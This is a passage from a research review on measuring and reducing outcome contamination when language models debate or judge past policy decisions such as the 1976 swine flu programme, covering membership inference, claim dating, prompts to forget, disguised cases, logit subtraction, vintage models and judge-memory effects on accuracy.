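Zhang and Stadie then looked for jumps in commercial and open models. They compared four leading models, including GPT-5.5, with two control models, and none of the four showed a significant jump at its own cutoff. They did find a significant jump of 0.078 when they compared GPT-5.5 with archived forecasts by older models in its family. Its jump in the first comparison was 0.034 and not significant, so the evidence that GPT-5.5 was contaminated is moderate. The first comparison could not reliably detect jumps smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so it doesn't rule out contamination in the other three models.

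These methods would be hard to apply to a test built from old decisions. The swine flu programme, the missile crisis and Blockbuster's refusal all came long before any current model's cutoff, so there is no jump at the cutoff to look for. The second method would need a control model whose training data doesn't reveal how any of them ended. A vintage model might qualify, but the ones available are small and probably too weak for a fair comparison.

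### Estimating whether a model has read a text

Membership inference tries to establish whether a text was in a model's training data. One method, Min-K%, takes the tokens (words or parts of words) in the text to which the model gives the lowest probabilities, often the lowest 20%, and averages the logarithms of those probabilities. A text from the training data should contain few very unlikely tokens, so a high average suggests that the model was trained on the text.

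*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested Min-K% and four similar measures on seven open models, using 42,800 short prompts about the shares of 50 large American companies. Each prompt had a date between 2019 and 2024. The models had different training cutoffs, so a useful measure should distinguish models whose training data covered a prompt's date from those whose data did not. The best measures appeared to do this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99.

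But the models with later cutoffs were also mostly newer and better, and gave higher probabilities to almost any text. Once Roy and colleagues adjusted for the probabilities each model usually gives, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, no better than guessing, so the measures had been picking up differences between models rather than what each model remembered.

The paper also combined the five measures with the time between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff. The combined score separated the two groups perfectly, but only because the cutoff defined the groups. An earlier version reported that filtering out contaminated predictions greatly improved a trading strategy. The revised version withdraws that claim, partly because the earlier one charged trading costs to the other strategies but not to its own. In the corrected results, leaving out the weakest model worked better than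 any of the filters.

Where a model's training data is open, researchers can search it for the text. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for OLMo-2, whose main training corpus is indexed. They took up to three 14-word passages from each of the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes, using only passages that had not appeared in any earlier one, and searched the index for them. They found passages from 68% of the documents released up to 2021 and from none released since 2023. The latest document with a match was from November 2022, a year before the model's published cutoff. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K% could barely distinguish the ones they found from the ones they didn't (AUC 0.54).

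Counting passages is much more reliable than membership inference, but it works only when the training data is open and the wording matches exactly. For a policy case, both methods also depend on choosing the right text to test for. A model's training data may lack Sencer's memorandum to his superiors but include dozens of articles that describe what became of his programme. Testing only for the case file would miss those articles.

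### Dating the claims in an argument

The final approach examines the reasons a model writes for its forecast. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) use a language model to split these reasons into separate factual claims and sort the claims into nine categories. Definitions and lasting facts pass without a search, and claims that state the result or its consequences count as leaked. For the rest, the system checks when each claim became public, searching the web if the date looks doubtful, and compares that date with the date of the forecast.

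A leaked claim matters more if the forecast depends on it. To measure this, the system repeats the forecast with different subsets of the claims. A claim's Shapley value, φ, is the average change in the forecast's score when that claim joins the others, over all the orders in which they could be added. The leakage rate is then

sum of |φ| over the leaked claims / sum of |φ| over all the claims.

In one example, a model had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would be punished for his tweet about buying out Tesla. Its reasons contained seven claims. Three were about events in August. Three others were about a settlement with the regulator, which the model dated to late August. A search showed that the settlement came on 29 September. The last claim revealed the outcome because it mentioned Musk's $20 million fine. The leakage rate was 46%.

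Zhang and colleagues also built TimeSPEC, which applies these checks while a forecast is being made. A model searches for pages from before the forecast date and drafts a forecast with reasons. The system removes claims that fail the date check, searches again for replacements, and makes the final forecast using only the claims that passed. They compared it with three simpler methods on 2,769 yes-or-no questions, 1,942 of them about events before the models' cutoffs and 827 about events after. These are the results for one of the three models, Qwen3.5-35B, where accuracy is one minus the Brier score:

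| Method | Leakage, events before cutoff | Accuracy, events before cutoff | Leakage, events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only earlier information | 5.2% | 80.5% | 0.6% |
| The same, with a review of the claims | 1.6% | 79.9% | 0.5% |
| Date-restricted search | 13.1% | 85.4% | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 83.9% | 3.7% |

The last column separates search leakage from memory, because the model's training data could not include the outcomes it was forecasting. Without search, the model made almost no leaked claims. With date-restricted search, leaked claims accounted for 16.7% of the weight behind its forecasts, compared with 17.0% and 18.5% for the other two models. This is good evidence that the examples Paleka and colleagues collected were not isolated.

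This method suits debate because it works on arguments, which debaters produce plenty of. Researchers can also use it to find which sentence caused the problem. But it detects only what a model writes down. Knowing the outcome can shape a debater's argument even if the argument mentions no later fact, as with the takeover reports written with hindsight.

Sorting mistakes can also let leaks through. In the Musk example, the system classified the three August events as timeless definitions, so it never checked their dates. The events happened to be early enough that this didn't cause a leak.

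### Remembering the verdict but not the result

A model may have learned the later verdict on a policy without being able to recall any figures, just as many people who could not say how many Americans received the swine flu vaccine would still call the programme a fiasco. This matters less for share prices, where the reference answer is a price or a return. In a policy case the reference answer is often itself a verdict, and the people who wrote it may have read the same histories that are in the model's training data. A model could match that answer without recalling any event from after the decision date.

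Roy and colleagues distinguish remembering a particular closing price from remembering a general story, such as technology shares rising in 2021. They count knowledge of lasting relationships, such as the effect of interest rates on growth stocks, as genuine financial knowledge. In policy, a story and a lasting lesson can be hard to tell apart. "Don't commit to vaccinating everyone before the virus has spread" could be a sound principle an adviser might have stated in 1975, or a summary of what critics wrote about the 1976 swine flu vaccination program.

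None of the experiments above tests for absorbed verdicts, and most of the methods seem likely to miss them. Membership inference tests whether particular texts were in the training data, but a verdict may come from hundreds of articles that share no wording. Researchers could ask a model directly whether the programme was a mistake, but a "yes" could also come from good reasoning about the case file or a general dislike of large government programmes.

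Dating a model's claims can reveal some of its knowledge of the outcome. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that had to rank five healthcare shares as of 1 December 2019, before anyone knew of Covid-19. A review of its claims removed the open references to the pandemic, but a vaguer mention of a "vaccine development catalyst" remained, and the ranking was still almost perfect. The full evaluation later caught that claim because its source dated from March 2020. A principle about not vaccinating too early has no such source, so the system could easily classify it as timeless and accept it.

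Comparing scores with those of a clean model is more promising, because it measures the advantage from later knowledge of any kind. Looking for a jump at the cutoff would work less well, because verdicts take time to form. The Harvard study of swine flu, for example, appeared two years after the decision. For decisions made shortly before the cutoff, a model may have seen the result but no settled opinion about it. The effect of absorbed verdicts would then fade gradually and look like the ordinary loss of accuracy over time.

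Zhang and Stadie also tried a test for partial memory, which compares a model's answers across reworded versions of a question. After calibration, it detected the planted contamination in their two Qwen copies, but on leading models it failed a stability check they had set in advance.

The same two-copy design could measure the effect of a verdict. Researchers would train one copy of a model on articles that call a few hundred obscure decisions wise or foolish without reporting any results. They would train the other copy on the same articles with those judgments removed. Both copies would then judge debates about the decisions. If the first copy voted more often than the second for the side its articles supported, the difference would show how far a verdict alone can sway a judge.

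## Ways of keeping the outcome from the models

Researchers who suspect that a model knows how a case ended can try to suppress that knowledge, or they can switch to another model or case so that the model doesn't know the outcome. Suppression takes little effort and lets them keep famous cases like the swine flu programme, but the evidence that it works is weak. Switching is more reliable, but it rules out most of the decisions people would think of first.

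### Telling the model to forget

The simplest method is an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 22 March 1976". *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this simulated ignorance and compares it with true ignorance, where an event happened after the model's training data ended.

They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments on Metaculus. The answers to 201 of them became known before the earliest of the nine knowledge cutoffs, so every model could have learned them. The answers to the other 276 came after the latest cutoff. The instruction told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If it worked, they should have done equally well on both sets, and this gap should have been close to zero:

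gap = average Brier score on later questions − average Brier score on earlier questions.

The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, but 91% on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. If so, policy and strategy cases are among those where the instruction is least likely to work.

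The later questions were not much harder for people. Metaculus forecasters had a Brier score of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. But some of the remaining gap may not come from remembered answers, since Zhang and Stadie found that forecasts get worse as events move further past the cutoff, even when a model has memorised no results. The 52% therefore probably overestimates how much memory survives the instruction. This decline is unlikely to explain the whole remaining gap, though, because the two models that Li and colleagues plotted by quarter each got sharply worse at their own cutoffs, which were several months apart.

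The models' written reasons rarely revealed leaks. An automated check found no reference to later information in more than 98% of them. Models trained to reason at length referred to later information slightly less often than the others but had a larger gap, 0.086 compared with 0.064. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that similar conflicts suggested a chance of around 10–20%, then answered 4%. The text doesn't show whether this was good judgment or a memory of what happened. Other leaks were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the application, but they did so after the cutoff date it had been told to observe.

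Better prompt wording helps. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds two short steps before the answer. In the first, self-recall, the model states its own cutoff. In the second, question-recall, it writes a sentence of relevant facts with their years. For the swine flu case, a model might write that its knowledge ends in March 1976, and then that a laboratory identified the virus at Fort Dix that February.

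They tried this on questions whose answers depend on later events that the question doesn't mention. GPT-4o gave the correct answer for the cutoff 50.5% of the time with a plain instruction and 66.4% with both steps. They also asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. Its success rate rose from 72.0% to 89.5%.

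The correct answer to all 900 questions was "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100%. Asai and colleagues also did not compare the results with those for events the models could not have known about. Their results show that recall-based prompts make models follow the instruction more often. For a debate, it matters more whether the models then judge a decision as a model that did not know the outcome would, which the results do not show.

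Debaters also have to argue at length, which may make them more likely to draw on later facts. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its success on the questions about indirect effects fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads a model to retrieve the later facts. On the 900 events, however, step-by-step reasoning improved Llama's score, so the effect depends on the question. An instruction takes almost no effort to add, so researchers may as well include one, but they shouldn't assume that it hides the outcome.

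### Disguising the case

If a model can't keep what it learned about 1976 out of its answers, researchers can change the names, dates and places in the case file and leave the rest. This might prevent the model from recognizing that the case is about 1976.

Suppose researchers replace Ford, CDC and Fort Dix with "the president", "the health agency" and "an army camp", and remove the year. The file still contains a plan to vaccinate 213 million people, roughly the American population in the mid-1970s, and a reference to a similar virus that killed about 500,000 of the country's citizens 58 years earlier. Anyone who recognizes the earlier outbreak as the 1918 pandemic can work out that the year is 1976.

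Numbers are fairly easy to disguise. Multiplying every population, death toll and cost by 0.3 gives a country that wants to vaccinate 64 million people for $40 million and once lost 150,000 to a pandemic. These figures are no longer recognisable as those of the United States. On the invented figures used earlier, the harm that the programme could prevent falls from $2.7 billion to $810 million. The cost falls by the same proportion, so vaccinating everyone is still worthwhile if the chance of an epidemic is above about 5%.

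But the story is still recognisable. A new virus has infected several hundred recruits at one camp and killed one of them, and nobody has found it spreading anywhere else. It resembles the cause of a terrible pandemic two generations ago, and the government has days to decide whether to vaccinate everyone. A reader who knows the 1976 programme would probably identify it from this description, as would a model trained on accounts of it.

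Disguising the case any further would mean removing facts that matter to the decision. The virus's confinement to one camp was the best reason to wait, the earlier pandemic was the main reason to act, and the manufacturers' deadline explains why Ford didn't postpone the decision. Without these facts, the debaters would be arguing about whether to vaccinate people against an unspecified virus, which is a different and much less interesting question.

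A rough calculation shows why so few facts are enough. If a model has read about *N* decisions, and each of several independent facts fits a share *p* of them, the number of decisions that fit all the facts by chance is about

*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × …

If there are 10,000 decisions and each fact fits one in ten of them, four facts leave about one accidental match on average, and five leave 0.1. A realistic case file contains dozens of facts, many of which fit far fewer than one in ten decisions.

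The nearest evidence comes from finance. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) had eleven models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One test covered 2010 to 2020, which the models' training data could include, and another covered 2025, which it could not. They ranked the models by return relative to risk in each period and compared the rankings using a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones). The correlation averaged 0.779 with the original prompts and fell to 0.547 when they replaced names and ticker symbols. If the replacement had removed only the models' memory of past outcomes, the correlation should have risen, because the earlier ranking would have become a better guide to performance in 2025.

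This could be chance, since there were eleven models and one run in each condition. The names may also have carried information that the models had used legitimately, as "Centers for Disease Control" would in a policy case.

Researchers can check whether a case is well disguised by asking the model to name it, although a model that can't may still be influenced by what it remembers. A better check is to also test the model on a second version of the file with different evidence. For swine flu, they might add evidence that the virus had already spread to three other camps and a neighbouring country. A judge that relies on the file should then become more willing to vaccinate, whereas one that recognised the 1976 case and voted from memory would probably not change its vote.

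Disguise works best for obscure decisions with ordinary features, but models are also less likely to remember those. Disguising a famous decision well enough that models don't recognize it makes the case unrealistic.

### Subtracting the memory from the output

Another approach leaves the model's memory of the outcome intact but reduces how much it affects what the model writes. Before producing each token, a language model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Anyone with access to the scores can adjust them before they are converted.

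FinCAD, the method that Li, Wang and Ma propose, runs the same model twice for each token. One run sees the full file. The other sees only the name of the stock, the date and the task, with an instruction chosen to bring out whatever the model remembers. The two scores are then combined:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the file − α × score from memory.

Suppose a judge in the swine flu case has to write "stockpile" or "vaccinate". "Stockpile" scores 1 point higher when the judge has the file, for a probability of 73%, and 2 points higher when it answers from memory alone. If α is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and the probability falls to 62%.

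The difficulty is choosing α. A model may be confident that Nvidia's shares rose after a certain date because it remembers the price, or because it thinks well of Nvidia in general, and only the memory should be subtracted. To separate the two, FinCAD has the model complete a sentence about whether the stock went up or down after a given date. Its uncertainty, *H*, runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). Up to a fixed cap,

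α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (*H̄* − *H*)/Δ).

Here *H̄* is the model's average uncertainty about that stock over twelve dates, σ is how much that uncertainty varies between the dates, and α_max, σ_ref and Δ are constants. The subtraction is therefore largest when the model's uncertainty is unusually low for one date, and small when its uncertainty is the same for all of them.

Li, Wang and Ma tested FinCAD on five large companies. With it, Qwen2.5-14B ended up with 45% less money on average after trading from 2010 to 2020. For Nvidia, the amount fell from $1.09 million to $237,000. In 2025, when the model could not have remembered prices, FinCAD left three of the five results unchanged and raised the other two slightly. Across the eleven models, it increased the rank correlation between the two periods from 0.779 to 0.846. A more strongly worded instruction to ignore the future lowered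 the correlation to 0.482, which is another reason to doubt that instructions are enough.

The lower profits are harder to interpret than the better ranking. Any interference with a good trader's decisions would reduce its profits, whether or not it removed memories, and the unchanged results in 2025 mainly show that the subtraction turned off automatically. Li, Wang and Ma acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the change is due to memory and how much to reasoning. The method can also damage a model's general ability. With a fixed α, DeepSeek-7B lost 21 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, though most of the other losses were small.

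Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, take the memory from a separate pair of small models. They train one on material that the large model should forget and the other on material it should keep. Then

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (score from the "keep" model − score from the "forget" model).

The system makes a token less likely if only the "forget" model gives it a high score. Another version bans the tokens whose scores from the "forget" model most exceed their scores from the other small model.

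Merchant and Levy began with 294 large American mergers and selected 41 that a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model remembered and a smaller Gemma model mostly did not. They asked the large model which companies the buyer might consider acquiring, as of the end of the year before each deal. Both the formula above and the ban significantly reduced how often the model named the real target. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.9% to 77.6% with the formula and to 75.1% with the ban.

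The goal should be for a model to name the real target about as often as an equally able model that doesn't know the outcome, rather than as rarely as possible. A good analyst with no knowledge of the future would have guessed some of those targets, so a model that avoids them all is still being influenced by the outcome. A debater with the same problem might steer away from the option that the outcome happened to favour. Researchers usually don't know how often the uninformed model would name the target, so they can't tell how much suppression is right.

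Both methods were built for finance and would need substantial changes for policy. FinCAD's test for memory needs the same company on many dates, but Ford decided on the swine flu programme only once. FinCAD also uses up to 200 past price movements to find the instruction that best brings out memories, and a comparable set of policy outcomes would be hard to assemble. Researchers could adapt Merchant and Levy's method more easily, by training the "forget" model on later commentary about a decision and the "keep" model on documents from the time. This might even weaken verdicts that a model has absorbed without the facts. It would need testing, though, because a verdict affects the whole direction of an argument, unlike the name of a takeover target.

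The small models also have to format answers the way the large one does, or the adjustment can produce nonsense. Long, varied debate speeches would make that harder. Both methods need the model's token scores, so researchers can apply them to open models but generally not to the strongest commercial ones. Li, Wang and Ma's models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Models that stop in the past

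A vintage model needs no suppression, because its training data ends before the decision. The ChronoGPT models that Arunkumar and colleagues used as a baseline have recent cutoffs, but other teams have built larger models with much earlier ones. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text published between 1700 and 1913.

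Historians are also interested in such models. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes a workshop on them that the three organised in Zurich. Their project's Ranke-4B models have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, according to Luo and colleagues. In May 2026 the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, history-llms, listed no public collections.

It is hard to keep later text out of the training data, because a library may record the wrong date or an old book may have a modern introduction. An early 7-billion-parameter version of talkie correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed laws he had signed. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own data, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the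 American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to periodicals and other serials. The library catalogue gave the year each series began, so volumes from decades later passed the filter.

To look for leaks systematically, Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how surprising a model found the description of each event:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes.

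The vintage models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's stayed flat or fell slightly. The models were then asked about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the correct year and correct details that were not in the question. The looser standard required only the details.

The chat version of talkie met the strict standard for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and the looser one for 53.3%. For events after the cutoff, the figures were 0.0% and 0.9%. The version of TypewriterLM trained on more instructions scored 6.2% and 20.3% on events before its cutoff, and 0.1% and 0.6% on events after it.

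These are low rates of leakage, but a model that recalls little will also reveal few leaks. By the looser standard, TypewriterLM recalled only a fifth of the events its training data should have covered. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, its 0.6% recall of later events would mean that about 3% of them had leaked. This is a rough guess because some correct answers may be lucky and leaked events probably appear in very few documents. Talkie's leaks also involve some of the most famous events of the period, the ones a test builder would be most tempted to use.

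The larger problem is that these models are weak. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing scores about 25%. TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%. Part of the difference arises because the questions cover unfamiliar subjects and use modern English. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a modern model of the same design, removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Poor scans of old books also slow learning.

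Talkie can at least produce an argument on strategic questions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answer on whether a second world war was coming was no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". The answer also included warnings about "smouldering animosities" in Europe and possible conflict between China and Japan. This was a reasonable answer for 1930, but talkie's answers are inconsistent. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that another user got the answer that a world war would break out in 1936. Talkie also predicted that the sun would have stopped shining by 1999.

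Models trained only on historical text are not ready to debate policy. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, even GPT-4 debated too poorly for debate to beat consultancy. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026, and they estimate that enough historical text exists to train one comparable to the original ChatGPT. Both would be weaker than GPT-4, so a test that used them as debaters would mostly measure their lack of skill.

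The models' cutoffs also leave a gap around March 1976. Ranke-4B's cutoffs end in 1946, and the families of small models with yearly cutoffs begin in 2000. Luo and colleagues mention a series that reaches 1963, but its models have only 110 million parameters. Talkie could read the swine flu case file, but its training data ends before 1933, when scientists first isolated a human influenza virus, so the file would have to explain what a flu vaccine is.

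Vintage models are better suited to decisions made soon after their cutoffs. Britain left the gold standard in September 1931, less than nine months after talkie's cutoff, and the arguments on each side are well documented. Even for that decision, the model's most realistic use for now is as a baseline for how often a reader who doesn't know the outcome picks each option from the case file.

### Using outcomes that came after the cutoff

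A modern model can also be tested on an outcome too recent for it to know. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues recommend using only events that happened after the training cutoff of every model in the test.

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde did something similar for strategy. They held a tournament on 30 ventures, in which people and language models predicted how well each would do at raising money, and compared the predicted rankings with the actual one. For *n* ventures, if *d* is the difference between a venture's predicted and actual rank, the rank correlation is

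ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

This suits a test of debate because the ventures are real, nobody has to remove any details, and the amount raised is objective. Two AI systems could argue over which of two ventures will raise more, and 30 ventures provide 435 such pairs.

Each venture appears in 29 of those 435 pairs, however, so the pairs are not independent cases. With 30 ventures, a measured correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73, so a single tournament can distinguish good forecasters from poor ones, but not forecasters of similar skill. Raising money is also different from succeeding, since a venture can attract investors and then fail.

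Fundraising is convenient because the result arrives quickly, but policies usually take longer. Baicker and colleagues examined people about two years after Oregon's lottery began, and some effects of health insurance would take decades to appear. A test restricted to quick results will favour decisions such as takeovers and product launches, and good performance on these may not carry over to decisions about pensions or schools, which the test would leave out.

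Only the outcome has to come after the models' training cutoff, so the wait can be shorter if the decision was made before it. Vivalt tested forecasts this way, using experiments that economists had started earlier but reported in 2026. Researchers could do the same with policies by finding evaluations that are about to appear and writing the case file from documents that existed when the policy began. They would have to check for interim reports and news stories, since the training data may already contain early signs of success or failure.

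Another way to shorten the wait is to use an older model. GPT-5.1 has a cutoff of September 2024, so by October 2026 it could debate two years of outcomes. But the results apply to a model that newer ones have overtaken. To test the newest models, researchers have to start collecting outcomes again after each release.

Some fields supply far more cases than others. Jajal and colleagues found 1,648 takeover bids in four years that met their criteria, so at that rate 250 new ones would appear in about seven months. A national vaccine committee might need many years to make 250 recommendations. Researchers who want policy cases could combine similar choices made by many local governments, such as whether to change a bus fare or close a school. These decisions are less dramatic than Ford's but closer to the ones most officials would want help with.

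The main remaining danger is that a debater with internet access can look up a recent outcome. Date-restricted searches tested by Zhang and colleagues still leaked later information. Giving the debaters a fixed case file and no search tool prevents both problems.

### Unpublished and licensed cases

Some decisions already have outcomes but never reached the public web. Business schools, for example, sell teaching cases under licence, and each case usually describes a manager's situation up to the point of decision. BusinessCaseBench and similar collections therefore already have much of the structure a debate needs.

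A licence is much better at keeping the text of a case out of a model's training data than at keeping out the outcome. A model may never have been trained on a teaching case about Blockbuster and Netflix, but its training data certainly includes accounts of what happened to the two companies. Details of popular cases also appear online in student essays and published summaries. Someone who writes a case to teach a lesson usually knows the outcome, so the choice of facts may reflect hindsight even if the text stops at the decision date.

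Internal records are more promising because they could let researchers test strong models on realistic decisions with known outcomes, which none of the other remedies quite allows. For example, a hospital that chose between two suppliers five years ago has the papers its managers read, and perhaps figures on how the choice worked out. If it published neither, the result won't be in a model's training data, and researchers don't have to wait for the outcome.

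An organisation may share records of only the decisions it is proud of. It may also forbid sending them to an outside company's model, which would limit researchers to open models on their own computers. Other teams can't check the reference answers if the cases have to stay secret, but later models may learn any cases that are published, so a published collection would need new cases from time to time. The outcome also has to be secret, but a local newspaper will probably have reported a failed merger or a closed hospital ward.

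### Choosing between the remedies

Recent outcomes and unpublished decisions are the best options for testing debate on policy, because strong models can argue about realistic cases without having seen the results. A sensible test would take most of its cases from recent local decisions and add internal records where an organisation will share a complete set. Instructions and disguises are worth adding when they have no drawbacks, but neither reliably hides the outcome of a famous case such as swine flu. Researchers can still use such a case to practise writing case files or to study how debates change when a debater has already seen the outcome.

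| Remedy | Does the model really not know? | Is the case still realistic? | How long must one wait for the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction to forget | No, especially in politics | Yes | No wait |
| Recall-based prompts | No, though it follows the instruction more often | Yes | No wait |
| Disguised names, dates and places | Only if it fails to recognise the case | Less so as the disguise improves | No wait |
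| FinCAD or Merchant and Levy's method | Partly, and neither has been tested on policy | Yes, but the model's arguments may suffer | No wait |
| Vintage model | Mostly, apart from leaks | Yes for decisions soon after its cutoff, but the debaters are weak | No wait |
| Outcome after the cutoff | Yes, without search or early signs of the result | Yes | Months for fundraising, often years for policy |
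| Licensed teaching case | Often it does know, if the organisation is famous | Mostly, though hindsight may have shaped the text | No wait |
| Unpublished internal decision | Yes, if the outcome is unpublished too | Yes | No wait, but access may take time |

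## Debates in which the debaters or the judge know the outcome

Researchers who can't hide an outcome from every model can still choose who in the debate knows it. The judge is often a person, or a different model from the debaters, so the debaters may know how a case ended when the judge doesn't, or the reverse. It's also possible that both know or that neither does. Judge accuracy means something different in each of these four arrangements.

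| Debaters | Judge | What judge accuracy mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Know the outcome | Doesn't know it | Whether debaters can convey what they know |
| Don't know it | Doesn't know it | Whether debate improves foresight |
| Don't know it | Knows it | The judge's memory |
| Know it | Knows it | The judge's memory |

If two current models debated the swine flu decision before a human judge who had never heard of it, the models would have information the judge lacked, including that no epidemic came. The debate would resemble the reading-comprehension experiments, in which the debaters had read a story and the judge had not. If the judge voted for storing the vaccine, the debaters would probably have conveyed something about the outcome. That would be a real achievement, because one of them would have been arguing against that choice. But Ford's advisers in March 1976 didn't know whether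 an epidemic would come, so the result wouldn't show that debate could have helped Ford.

When neither the debaters nor the judge know the outcome, everyone has to reason from the case file, as people do when a decision is still open. This arrangement is the right one for testing foresight. Scores will be lower because even a perfect judge of decision quality can't predict luck. In the earlier invented example, such a judge would match only 60% of the results. An accuracy of 58% could therefore be impressive here but poor in a debate where the debaters know the outcome.

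A judge who knows the outcome can often vote correctly without reading the debate. Researchers can still use informed judges to study bias by comparing their verdicts with those of uninformed judges who read the same transcripts.

### Whether debaters may mention later events

Debaters who know the outcome have reason to use it, so researchers need a rule about citing later events. Without such a rule, one debater can write that swine flu never spread and the other that it killed thousands that November, and the judge can't tell who is right. Reading-comprehension debates avoid this by verifying quotations. In Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), markers show the judge which quotations are genuine.

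Researchers could do the same with a past decision by adding a reliable account of the outcome to the text that debaters may quote. This would work for event questions, but it would make them easy, since one verified sentence can settle whether an epidemic came. It would work badly for choice questions, because a judge who reads in a verified quotation that no epidemic came may turn against mass vaccination for that reason. The test should avoid this outcome bias.

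For choice questions, debaters should argue only from what people knew on the decision date, and researchers would need a filter to enforce this. No published debate experiment seems to have used one. A program could hold each speech back from the judge, split it into claims and look for each claim in the case file. It would pass the claims it found there. For the rest, it would check when the facts became public, much as Zhang and colleagues' TimeSPEC does for forecasts, and reject any from after the decision. If it rejected a claim, the debater would rewrite the speech, because deleting the claim would leave a gap that could show the judge which side later events had favoured.

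Suppose the debater arguing for a stockpile writes, "All the known infections are at Fort Dix. The virus will die out by summer. The vaccine will paralyse some of the people who take it." The filter accepts the claim about Fort Dix, which is in the case file, and rejects the claim about paralysis, because nothing in the file links this vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome. The claim about summer is harder to classify, because an adviser could have made that forecast in March 1976, but nobody could honestly have been so sure of it. The filter might allow it only as a stated probability with reasons.

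Even then, a debater who knows about the paralysis can devote a whole speech to the general risk of injecting 200 million people. Every sentence might be one a careful adviser could have written at the time. The filter can't remove the emphasis on that risk, just as a check for later facts can't remove the hindsight from a takeover report.

Researchers could measure how much knowledge of the outcome still gets through the filter by asking readers who don't know the case to guess the outcome from the filtered transcripts. A second group would guess from debates between equally able models that don't know the outcome. If the first group guesses better, the filter is letting some of that knowledge through. Equally able models that don't know the outcome are available only for recent cases, so researchers would have to test the filter on recent decisions before relying on it for old ones.

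### How a judge's memory distorts the score

Let *m* be the share of cases whose outcome the judge remembers, and *a* the probability that the judge is right about any other case. If the judge always votes as it remembers, and the reference answer agrees with the outcome, then

accuracy = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

In a hypothetical example, a judge that remembers 30% of outcomes and gets 55% of the rest right scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.55, or 68.5%. It does little better than guessing on the cases it doesn't remember, but a reader might take the overall score as a sign of good judgment.

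The judge's memory of outcomes also makes real improvements look smaller. If a better debate protocol raises *a* from 55% to 65%, the score rises only 7 points, from 68.5% to 75.5%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two proportions, researchers would need about 642 cases per protocol to detect the improvement, compared with about 373 if the judge remembered nothing.

A debate can also raise the score without improving judgment. A judge may not connect a short question about a vaccine with 1976 until a debater mentions Fort Dix. If such reminders raise *m* from 0.3 to 0.5, accuracy rises by 9 points to 77.5%, a larger gain than the one from the protocol that really was better. To check for this, researchers could show some judges only the names, dates and places from the transcript. If accuracy still rises, the judges are probably remembering the outcome.

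The formula changes when the reference answers rate decision quality instead of following the outcome. If the outcome agrees with the reference answer in a share *r* of the remembered cases, then

accuracy = *mr* + (1 − *m*)*a*.

With *r* at 60%, a judge that would be right 80% of the time without memory of the outcomes scores only 74% if it remembers 30% of them. Memory lowers this good judge's score because, in the cases it remembers, the judge votes for whatever happened to succeed.

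Correcting a score for memory depends on *m*, the share of cases the judge remembers, which is hard to estimate. Suppose a judge scores 65% without seeing any debate and 68.5% after debates, with its answers scored against the actual outcomes. If it was guessing on every case it didn't remember, *m* is 0.3 and its accuracy on those cases after a debate is 55%. But if it could already predict 55% of those cases from the case file, *m* is 0.22 and its accuracy on them after a debate is about 60%. Both corrections also assume that the debate didn't help the judge remember more outcomes.

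### Human judges and better-informed debaters

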